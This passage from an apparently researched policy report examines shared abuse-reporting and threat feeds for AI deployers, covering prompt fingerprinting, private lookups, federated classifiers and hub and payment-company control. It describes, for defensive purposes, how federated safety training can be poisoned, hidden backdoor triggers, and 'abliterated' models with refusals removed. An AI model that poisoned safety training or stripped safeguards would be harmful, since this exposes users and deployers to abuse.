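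Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct a prompt from the finished code. An easier attack is to guess the prompt, compute its code without flipping any bits, and compare the result with the shared code. A correct guess will differ from the shared code in about 92 bits, whereas two random codes differ in about 384. More noise would make guesses harder to confirm, but it would also make the code less useful. With α = 1, the right entry came first in only 44% of searches of a smaller log. The weakness is common to fingerprints that preserve similarity. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) reports an attack that reconstructed parts of people's browsing history from the codes in FLoC, an advertising system that Google tested and later dropped.

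### How many reports would be right

Harmful requests may be so rare that even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 2,000 deployers together handle 20 million requests a day, of which 2,000 are harmful, an average of one per deployer. Each request goes through a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Rule for flagging a request | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Precision |
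|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier flags it | 1,800 | 199,980 | 0.9% |
| Two classifiers with independent errors agree | 1,620 | About 2,000 | 45% |
| Two classifiers agree, and the second repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 1,620 | About 20,000 | 7.5% |
| Two copies of the same classifier agree | 1,800 | 199,980 | 0.9% |

If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second wrongly flags only 1% of the 199,980 harmless requests that the first one flagged. It also misses a tenth of the 1,800 harmful requests that the first one caught, leaving 1,620. If two deployers run the same classifier with the same settings, it gives the same request the same score both times, so their agreement adds no information.

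The third row is probably closer to what deployers would get, because different classifiers often flag the same harmless texts. Giving one model two differently worded instructions may not help much either, because the labelling biases Kath and colleagues describe were in the same direction across several datasets and prompts.

At 0.9% precision, automatic blocking based on shared reports would block far more innocent people than abusers. If every flagged request came from a different user and each report lasted 30 days, the shared list would contain about six million innocent people and 54,000 abusers. Even at 45% precision, 55% of the people on the list would be innocent.

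A deployer should therefore have a person check each flag before reporting it. One classifier would give each deployer about 100 flags a day, which would take an hour and 40 minutes to review at a minute each. If two independent classifiers both had to flag a request, fewer than two flags a day would remain. Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly confirm 2% of the harmless ones. Precision after review would then be 30% with one classifier and about 97% with two. This review requires someone to read users' prompts, which some deployers have promised not to do.

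Accuracy is much better for private model servers left open to the internet, such as many of the exposed Ollama hosts. Their owners expect no outside visitors, so nearly every request from a stranger is unwanted. Arpaci and colleagues describe a rule used by CANARIE, a network provider for Canadian universities and research institutes. The rule treats an outside address as malicious if it contacts more than a set number of institutions within a certain time. In an earlier study, it had a recall of 95% for attacks on several institutions. The rule would work badly for public chatbots, because an ordinary customer might use three of them in one afternoon.

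### Checking a list without revealing the question

A subscriber may want to check a list without showing its operator every item. Google Safe Browsing, which warns people about dangerous websites, does this by sending only the first bits of a fingerprint. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux (2015), in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing*, explain the basic method:

1. The browser computes a 256-bit fingerprint of a web address and compares its first 32 bits with a list stored on the device.
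2. If they are not on the list, the browser opens the page and sends Google nothing.
3. If they are, the browser sends those 32 bits to Google.
4. Google returns every full fingerprint on its list that starts with them, and the browser checks whether its own is among these.

Google can't tell from one prefix which page a person wants to visit, because about 14,757 web addresses share each prefix, according to Trail of Bits' *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019). But a browser may send several related prefixes together, such as those for a shop and its shopping basket, which narrows the possibilities because few combinations of pages match them all. Gerbet and colleagues also warn that a list's operator could add the prefix of a harmless page to learn who visits it.

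The current version offers an optional relay run by another company. The relay receives the user's network address but cannot read the query, while Google can read the query but does not receive the address. The current version also has a mode in which the browser sends a query for every page not on a stored list of probably harmless sites. This mode catches new threats sooner but sends more queries.

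Prefixes protect prompts much less than they protect web addresses. The 14,757 pages come from the whole web, but an observer of prompts needs to consider only what people are likely to type. Suppose the observer has a list of a million likely prompts, including "How do I leave a violent husband?" With about 4.3 billion possible prefixes, the chance that any other prompt on the list shares this one's prefix is about 1 in 4,300. A query with that prefix is therefore a strong clue that someone typed that question. A full fingerprint gives even less protection, because the observer can compute fingerprints of guesses until one matches exactly.

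Services that check whether a password has leaked have the same problem. In *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, Li, Pal and colleagues (2019) studied one that received only 20 bits of each password's fingerprint. In a simulation, an attacker who knew those bits and the username guessed 71% of previously unleaked passwords within 1,000 attempts, 12 times the success rate without the bits. The researchers reduced this advantage to a factor of two by spreading common passwords across many groups, but each lookup then used 558 kilobytes instead of 32.

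Fingerprinting each word separately would not solve the problem. *An Effective Clustering Approach to Web Query Log Anonymization* (2010) explains that an attacker with an older, readable log of searches can identify disguised words by how often they appear together. Mixing a secret key into the fingerprints would stop outsiders from testing guesses, but all 2,000 deployers would need the key to check their own prompts, and any of them could misuse or leak it.

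For most lists, deployers don't need private lookup. A list of 300,000 full fingerprints takes up less than 10 megabytes, so each deployer could download it and run every check on its own machine. This would protect the deployer's users but not the people whose prompts were fingerprinted for the list, so a public feed should not contain fingerprints of users' prompts.

### Comparing logs without pooling them

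Deployers could discover that they have an abuser in common without showing each other their full logs. They could use private set intersection, a family of cryptographic methods for finding the items that several lists have in common. As *Comprehension from Chaos* (2022) explains, these methods fully reveal the shared items but reveal nothing about the rest.

Arpaci and colleagues developed a version with a threshold, so that an address comes to light only if a minimum number of members have recorded it. Suppose the minimum is two. The members share a secret key, which they use to turn each address into a straight line that starts at zero. Each member then sends a central computer one point on the line:

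- For address X, the key gives a line that rises by 7 at each step. Member 1 sends 7, its height after one step, and member 2 sends 14, its height after two.
- A line through those two points goes back to zero, so the computer knows that members 1 and 2 have the same address. It does not know which address.
- For address Y, the line rises by 5 at each step, and member 3 sends 15. A line through member 1's 7 and member 3's 15 goes back to 3, not zero, so they do not match.

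The numbers used in practice are huge and look random, so a single point reveals nothing to the computer. If the minimum is three, the method uses curves that can only be identified from three points. In a test on real network logs, the system compared up to 144,045 addresses from each of 33 institutions in 170 seconds. CANARIE's members currently send it their logs in readable form.

The method would not scale directly to 2,000 deployers, because the computer has to try combinations of members. With a minimum of three, it would have to try 5,456 combinations for 33 members and 1.3 billion for 2,000. Deployers could work in groups of a few dozen, but they would miss abusers who visited only one member of each group.

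Ordinary private set intersection is faster but less useful here, because it finds only items that every member has. With ten members, it would miss an abuser who had visited nine of them. *Multi-Party Private Set Intersection from Intersection-Gated Oblivious Pseudorandom Function* (2026) reports a running time of 8.8 seconds and 1,140 megabytes of traffic for ten parties with about a million items each.

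Cryptography also can't stop members from lying about their lists. A dishonest member could add 100,000 addresses it wanted to check and learn which ones other members had recorded. A higher minimum makes this harder because several members would have to cheat together. The methods detect exact matches, so they suit addresses and model files better than reworded prompts.

### Training a classifier together

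Deployers who can't share prompts could still use them to train a shared classifier. In federated training, a coordinator sends every member the same classifier. Each member trains its copy on its own labelled requests and returns the changed weights, but not the prompts. The coordinator averages the weights and sends out the result for another round.

Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, trained a federated classifier using 509 prompts divided among three simulated members. After ten rounds it labelled all 102 test prompts correctly, but so did a classifier trained on all the data together. The test was too easy to show whether federated training reduces accuracy.

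Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained a detector for unsafe behaviour in teams of AI agents and measured it by AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe task gets a higher score than a random safe one. A ready-made detector scored 0.51 on one set of tasks, about the same as guessing. Retraining it on that kind of task raised the score to 0.70, and their federated detector reached 0.73.

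In another test, four simulated operators with different kinds of tasks trained one detector together. It scored within 0.03 of a detector trained on all their data in one place. Detectors trained by a single operator failed on the others' tasks. This is a good reason to cooperate, but the shared detector was still far too inaccurate for automatic reports. Yu and colleagues chose a threshold at which it could flag up to 10% of safe tasks. At that rate, the 2,000 deployers in the earlier example would get about two million false alarms a day.

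Federated training would also require large data transfers. A classifier of Shieldstral's size has 3 billion weights, or about 6 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 2,000 deployers would send 12 terabytes in every round. Training only a small add-on with 1% as many weights would reduce this to 120 gigabytes. Every deployer would still need suitable hardware and reliable labels.

A malicious member can also poison the result by training on harmful examples. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a chatbot. When 20% of the members were malicious, the chatbot's score on one safety test fell from 91 to 61. Its score on a test of general usefulness rose slightly, so a coordinator who checked only usefulness would have missed the drop in safety. When 30% were malicious, the safety score was 52, and the best of seven existing defences raised it to only 62.

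Tao and colleagues brought it back to between 84 and 92 with a program that inspects each member's changes and gives suspicious ones less weight. But they had trained the program on examples of malicious changes, so it may work less well against a new kind of attack. *FedGraph* (2026) tests a defence against hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, with up to four malicious members out of ten. An open scheme could not rely on attackers staying in the minority, because one attacker could register as hundreds of deployers.

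Privacy and protection from poisoning also conflict. The changed weights can reveal something about a member's prompts. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the coordinator see only the sum of everyone's changes, would reduce that risk, but the coordinator could then no longer inspect each member's changes for signs of poisoning. Federated training might suit a dozen companies that know each other, but a first scheme for thousands of strangers should not use it.

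### A minimal design

The design below combines parts of the earlier cases, and nobody has deployed it. The closest existing system is a signed threat feed for prompt-shield, Munirathinam's free filter against prompt injection (hidden instructions that take over a model). In July 2026, Munirathinam knew of no other signed feed of this kind for language models.

The prompt-shield feed has one publisher, who signs each release on a computer never connected to the internet. The filter comes with the matching public key, so an attacker who took over the download server could stop updates but not add false entries. To replace a stolen key, the publisher has to release a new version of the filter, so deployers who never update would keep trusting the stolen key. Giving every key an expiry date would limit how long they trusted it.

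The minimal design would have several publishers, so that deployers could drop one without losing everything. Their feeds would contain fingerprints of malicious model files, descriptions of attacks, and addresses that had broken into private model servers. They would leave out prompts and accounts. An entry for an address might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
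| Number | 5012 | Subscribers can ask for everything newer |
| Identifier | 198.51.100.24 | The address to check |
| Reason code | Used a private model server without permission | Subscribers can ignore reasons they don't care about |
| Evidence | Three deployers; a person checked each report | Subscribers can judge how reliable the entry is |
| Original source | Publisher P | Copies of an entry don't count as separate evidence |
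| Expiry | 48 hours after publication | A forgotten entry stops working |
| Status | Active | Other values are "test only" and "retracted" |

Google's Safe Browsing already uses some of these ideas. Its developer reference page, *Method*, describes codes for threat types, a time limit on each answer, and a mark for entries that software should not enforce. A publisher could use such a mark to try out new entries without blocking anyone. The page also includes a rule that software should disregard any threat entry containing a code the software does not recognise. That rule would prevent the mistake of the mail programs that treated every answer from a blocklist as a listing.

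Each feed's publisher would promise always to list a specific fictitious entry and never to list another. The subscriber's software would check for both after every download and ignore the feed if the first was missing or the second was present. New subscribers would at first only record matches. After a few weeks, they could see how many of their own customers each feed would have affected and choose whether to warn, ask for a login or block.

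Publishers would have to answer appeals as quickly as RFC 6471 recommends for mail blocklists. Deployers would need a record of each decision to handle complaints. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) proposes a "Decision Trace" that contains the rule, the evidence and the outcome. The trace would stay on the deployer's machine.

A publisher closing down would give a month's notice and then issue a signed final release with no active entries. If it disappeared without notice, its last release would expire after a week, and subscribers' software would stop using it and alert the owner. Without the signing key, somebody who bought the abandoned domain could not block anyone.

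### One report from start to finish

1. On Monday at 8 a.m., company A discovers that a stranger at 198.51.100.24 has used its private model server all night to write scam messages. An employee checks the logs, closes the server to outsiders and reports the address, the time and a reason code to publisher P. The prompts stay with A.
2. By 11 a.m., two other companies have reported the same address. P checks that the three are unrelated and publishes entry 5012, which will expire on Wednesday at 11 a.m.
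3. Company B runs a public chatbot and downloads P's feed every hour. Its software verifies the signature and the test entries. B asks for an extra login step when one publisher lists an address, and blocks only when two publishers have separate evidence.
4. On Tuesday at 9 a.m., the internet provider assigns the address to another household. Somebody there uses B's chatbot, has to complete the extra step and complains. The notice on the screen gives the entry's number, so B exempts this customer and forwards the complaint to P.
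5. At 2 p.m., P confirms that the provider reassigns its addresses daily and that nobody has reported this one since Monday. It publishes entry 5090, which retracts 5012.
6. By 3 p.m., B's software has downloaded the retraction and removed the extra step for everyone at that address. Publisher Q had copied the entry and named P as its source, so Q's software retracts the copy too.

If B had blocked every address on any list, the household would have lost access to the chatbot until B dealt with the complaint. If nobody had complained, the extra step would have continued until Wednesday morning.

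The hourly download matters because attackers move quickly. Arpaci and colleagues cite a security company's estimate that over 40% of attacks on institutions reach a second one within an hour. In the example, P published the entry three hours after the first report, so many attackers would already have moved to another target. P could publish after a single report, but then one dishonest deployer could get a competitor's office listed. Even with a minimum of three, deployers could collude to do this, so P would also need to track how reliable each reporter had been.

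## Who takes part, who pays and who gains control

Publisher P's feed works only if at least three deployers report an address, somebody checks their reports and somebody pays for the checking. Any deployer can ignore the scheme and run a model with no filter. How much that weakens everyone else's protection depends on what the abuser wants.

### When one careless deployer matters

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to describe three ways in which a group's safety can depend on its members' work:

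- With total effort, the wall is as strong as all the builders' work added together. A scam that needs more computing power than one small deployer has must spread across many of them, so every deployer that filters makes it smaller.
- With a weakest link, the attackers climb over the lowest part of the wall. Somebody who wants one recipe for a poison needs only one deployer without a filter.
- With a best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters. Once somebody has written a good rule against a new jailbreak, every deployer can copy it.

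Suppose two companies, A and B, both benefit from checking reports. If together they already spend X hours a week on it, one more hour is worth $100/X to A and $40/X to B, and it costs whichever company does it $20. A stops at 5 hours, where another hour is worth what it costs. B would have paid for 2 hours on its own, but A already does more than that, so B does nothing. The best total for the two companies would be 7 hours, because ($100 + $40) / 7 is $20. With ten companies like B, the best total would be 25 hours, but A would still do 5 and the other ten would do none.

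This is the total-effort case. Varian finds that in both this case and the best-shot case, whoever gains most relative to their costs does all the work and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, A has no reason to do more than B, so neither does more than 2 hours. Adding members then makes things worse, because each newcomer might care even less. Among thousands of deployers, some make no effort at all because they have forgotten that their server is running.

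### Casual and determined abusers

A simple model shows how many deployers would have to filter before abusers gave up. Suppose a share s of deployers have a filter that always catches a certain request, and the rest have none. An abuser tries deployers at random. Each try costs c in time or money, and a useful answer is worth v. The next try succeeds with probability 1 − s, so it is worth making as long as (1 − s) × v is more than c. The abuser therefore gives up only when s is above 1 − c/v. With invented numbers:

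| | Casual abuser | Determined abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a useful answer | $1 | $1,000 |
| Share of deployers that must filter, at 20 cents a try | More than 80% | More than 99.98% |
| Share of deployers that must filter, at $50 a try | None, because the first try costs too much | More than 95% |

Below these thresholds, filters only cause delay. If half of all deployers filter, both abusers need two tries on average and spend 40 cents. If 90% filter, the casual abuser gives up, while the determined one needs ten tries on average and spends $2.

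Making it harder to switch can therefore matter more than recruiting the last few deployers. If 96% of deployers filter, the determined abuser carries on when each try costs 20 cents but stops when it costs $50. A deployer could make switching harder by requiring a deposit or an identity check, but honest customers would have to accept it too. Abuse signals are more selective. If a reported address triggers an extra login at the next deployer, the abuser needs a new address for each switch. A public directory of unfiltered services would undo most of the benefit of these measures, because the abuser could go straight to one of those services.

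Somebody who runs a model at home never has to switch deployers and will not join any scheme. Avoiding safeguards this way is also getting easier. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

Still, many people use a hosted service even when they could download the model. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) identified 23,947 image models whose descriptions advertise something that at least one major model hub forbids or restricts. Most were for sexual content, much of it probably legal, and many copied characters from films and games. Two companies offered 3,930 of these models as online services, so their filters could check every request sent to those services. The companies don't publish how often customers use the services.

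The history of image generators also suggests that filters on hosted services help. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed service with filters and user accounts that it could suspend. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model with a filter that users could easily switch off. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals, even though its filters were imperfect. Versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making such images. OpenAI had also removed sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, so the filters don't fully explain the difference.

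### What happened after other services closed

Police have repeatedly shut down booters, websites that knock other people's servers offline for a few dollars a month. When one closes, its customers can move to another, much as someone abusing an AI model can move between deployers. In December 2022 an international operation seized 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then running. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 of the 48 came back, typically within a day, but that their new addresses got 80% to 90% fewer visits. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% and recovered within about six weeks, though some of the drop may have been seasonal because attacks often decline around Christmas. After police seized 11 booters in May 2023, all of them returned and the number of attacks hardly changed.

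The researchers also recorded visits to the seized sites from 653,107 internet addresses. About 75% visited only one of the sites, and under 1% visited more than ten. The log did not include visits to booters that were still running, so the figures probably undercount the people who looked for a replacement. Even so, most visitors seem closer to the casual abuser in the model.

Studies of Reddit found a similar split. *The Great Ban* (2024) found that 15.6% of affected users left after the site banned many communities at once. Those who stayed posted much less and became slightly less toxic on average, but some became far more toxic. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned communities to new websites, where they were less active and attracted fewer newcomers. Members of one community also became more hostile.

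Closing a service therefore seems to drive away many casual users and leave a smaller, more committed group. A filter that refuses a request is a much milder obstacle than a police seizure, so voluntary filtering would probably affect determined abusers less than these cases suggest.

### Who would bother to report

A deployer that installs a filter gets some of the benefit itself, but reporting an attack mostly helps other deployers, because the reporter has already dealt with it. In the earlier example, a deployer with 100 flags a day needed an hour and 40 minutes to check them, which costs about $12,000 a year at $20 an hour.

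A scheme can tolerate many free riders because downloading a shared list doesn't use it up. Suppose an attacker visits 100 of 2,000 deployers, and the publisher needs three reports before it lists an address. If 2% of deployers report what they see, the chance of getting at least three reports is about 32%. If 10% report, it is over 99%. The scheme therefore needs a minority of deployers to report reliably, while the rest can just download the list.

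DCC's licence requires users to take part in its network. This requirement works because the software counts messages automatically. If deployers had to submit reports that involved judgement, many would probably submit careless ones to keep their access. A publisher would do better to run decoy model servers, as blocklist operators run spam traps. The decoys could provide many of the reports about hijackers, but they would reveal little about abuse by a public chatbot's registered customers.

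### What each source of money did to the earlier schemes

| Source of money | Example | Survival | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own time and servers | Osirusoft | Closed during an attack in 2003 | No funder to please |
| Payments from larger users | Spamhaus | Still running after 28 years | Users can leave, but few good alternatives remain |
| Fees for faster removal | UCEPROTECT | Helps fund a free service | Can profit from its own mistakes |
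| A parent company | SORBS | Closed by its owner in 2024 | The owner decides alone |
| Grants and donations | IFTAS's image scanning | Closed in 2025 | Depends on what funders consider their mission |
| Free hosting by a member | Lantern | Still running | Would need a new host if Meta withdrew |
| Technology companies and foundations | ROOST | Raised money for its first four years | Some funders also develop AI models |

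These organisations did different work, so the table can't isolate the effect of funding. Still, payments from larger users have the best record. They give the operator a regular income and a reason to avoid errors.

Raising money this way would be harder for a feed that serves AI deployers. Suppose the feed costs $150,000 a year, enough for a small staff and some servers. If a tenth of 2,000 deployers paid, each would owe $750. A start-up might pay that to keep hijackers off its machines, but a hobbyist would not. The most likely funders are therefore hosting companies and large AI developers, and both have commercial interests in what the feed lists.

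### Five ways to lose control of a shared filter

An operator can use a shared resource for its own benefit, as MAPS did when it started charging for a database that volunteers had helped build. Funders and leading members can do the same by changing the agenda, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did when they decided to use the Frontier Model Forum to counter distillation.

A dominant subscriber can gain control without paying. In the Harris dispute, MAPS's listing lost most of its effect once AOL and Microsoft ignored it. If one hosting company ran half the chatbots that used a feed, the publisher would probably hesitate to list anything that company objected to.

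Governments can apply pressure through private companies. In a 2025 letter, the attorneys general of 47 US states asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to cut off sellers of tools for making sexual deepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Few people would object to that aim, but officials could use the same kind of letter against something more controversial, without a new law or a court order.

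The remaining danger comes from companies outside the scheme that deployers can't easily do without, such as model hubs and payment companies.

### Hugging Face and NVIDIA

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. In November the site still hosted other models by the same creator and similarly advertised models by other people. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed only the GLM-5.3 version.

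The policy leaves a question open, because a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for crime. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, says it turns a model into "an answering machine". After the break-in that summer, Hugging Face itself needed a model that would analyse malicious code. Anthropic, however, found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safeguards were removed. Alan Woodward, a security researcher, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks mass distribution of models without them is a different matter.

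Hugging Face may soon belong to NVIDIA, which agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, says the site has more than 18 million users and promises that it will stay open to every model developer and will not require NVIDIA's chips. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) summarises in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December, NVIDIA still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

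NVIDIA also makes safety classifiers and helped lead the drafting of SAFE. After the purchase, one company could influence which models deployers find, which classifier the hub recommends and how the industry reports accidents. There is no evidence that NVIDIA plans to abuse this position. But a deployer who downloads both a model and its filter from Hugging Face would depend on NVIDIA's promises, and Huang doesn't mention in his announcement any outside body that could enforce them.

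### Card companies and Civitai

Civitai is a model hub for image generation, and many of its users made sexual images of real people. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). Civitai then banned models made to imitate real people, and blamed pressure from payment companies and new rules in the US and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

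Users had time to save copies of the banned models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to move them to Hugging Face. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) counted 33,804 models of real people in a survey of Civitai. If the two counts are comparable, about one in seven of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face. Other copies may have gone elsewhere, although Tensor.Art, another hub, soon restricted such models under the same pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

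Wang and colleagues found that a similar movement had taken place a month earlier. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, many of its models appeared on CivArchive, an index of models with no published content policy. Of the 8,318 models on CivArchive that met the researchers' definition of harmful, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but still available through the index.

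### Whether to use these control points

The best argument for acting through hubs and payment companies is that there are few of them. CivArchive mostly links to files on other sites, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of those files to 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could remove all of these files far more easily than police could find everyone who uses them. But it relies heavily on user reports, and 62% of the repositories had no description that might prompt one. Kamachee and colleagues argue that added friction reduces harm even when it can't stop everybody. The model of the two abusers supports this for casual abusers, who might give up if they had to search for an AI model instead of clicking a link.

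Hubs could also share fingerprints of models they have removed and notify sites that host copies, as Wang and colleagues propose. This would slow the spread of exact copies but miss any file that somebody had altered.

Critics reply that such companies can do a lot of damage with a crude rule. Two of the Hugging Face repositories contained the same 9,982 files, of which only 365 were on the researchers' list. If Hugging Face deleted both repositories, it would also remove thousands of other models. Payment companies are even further from the content. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* acknowledges that people used the Civitai models to cause harm, but objects that the same companies then pressured Itch.io, a site for independent games. A game developer who loses income this way may have no contract with the card company and nobody there to appeal to.

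Hubs are better placed than payment companies to make these decisions, because they can inspect a file and remove it without closing a whole business. They should probably limit removals to narrow categories, such as malware and models made to generate sexual images of real people. Banning every model that doesn't refuse requests would also affect security researchers.

### Which safeguards have worked

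Competing lists protect subscribers only if the lists are independent and subscribers can easily switch between them. A mail server that used three blocklists kept most of its protection when one of them, SORBS, closed. A deployer can likewise subscribe to several feeds, but replacing a hub with three million models would be much harder. Competition also makes bans easier to evade. Civitai's users got around its ban by moving to a rival.

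Published criteria have been of limited use. Spamhaus had published the rule under which it listed the Austrian domain registry. Hugging Face's policy is also public, but outsiders still can't tell why the company removed one model and kept similar ones. They would learn more from a short public reason for each removal than from a longer policy.

Appeals have worked best for well-known victims. The IWF reversed its decision about Wikipedia within days, while a business that asked Razor for help still could not send email a week later. A deadline such as the seven days in RFC 6471 would help small deployers more if the publisher also had to report how often it missed the deadline.

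Freedom to copy the data has a better record. People who download an open classifier can keep using it after its developer loses interest, whereas MAPS's volunteers could not take their own reports to a rival. But a copied blocklist goes out of date within days, so the new operator would still need reporters and money. The operator also could not legally copy some resources, such as the fingerprint databases that IFTAS had permission to use.

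Limits on how much any one funder can contribute have hardly been tested. If nobody could provide more than 20% of a $150,000 budget, a feed would need at least five funders and would lose at most $30,000 when one left. But IFTAS asked dozens of foundations and could not raise enough money from all of them combined. A new feed would probably have to accept one large funder at first, publish the terms, and set a date for the limit to take effect.

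### Whether the law requires small deployers to filter

Few laws yet require the operator of a small, general-purpose chatbot to filter requests. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties for general-purpose models on their developers. A company that offers a chatbot usually has to tell users they are talking to a machine, but somebody who runs a model for purely personal use is not a deployer under the Act.

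Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 applies to services of any size where users can see each other's content, so a small website with a public gallery of generated images has to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. As passed, the Act generally did not cover a chatbot that only answers one user in private and does not search the web.

US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but doesn't require them to search for it. This gives a nervous deployer a reason not to search. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires sites that host users' content to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. California goes further for companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Since January 2026, it has required their operators to maintain a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide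 or self-harm. Lawmakers are revising many of these rules, so a deployer should check the current versions. For a small company with paying customers, losing its card processor may be a more immediate threat than any of these laws.

Varian's analysis suggests how a broader duty could work. Where safety depends on total effort, a fine should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, which will often be a model's developer or a large hosting company. Where safety depends on the weakest link, a court should set a standard of care and make only those who fall below it pay, because charging people for whatever harm occurs is not enough. For a small deployer, the standard might be a login and an up-to-date free classifier. That would cost little and give careless owners a reason to act, but it could not be enforced against the many hosts whose owners nobody can identify. If lawmakers set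 the standard much higher, hobbyists might move to a few large hosting companies, which would then have even more control over what everyone else can run.
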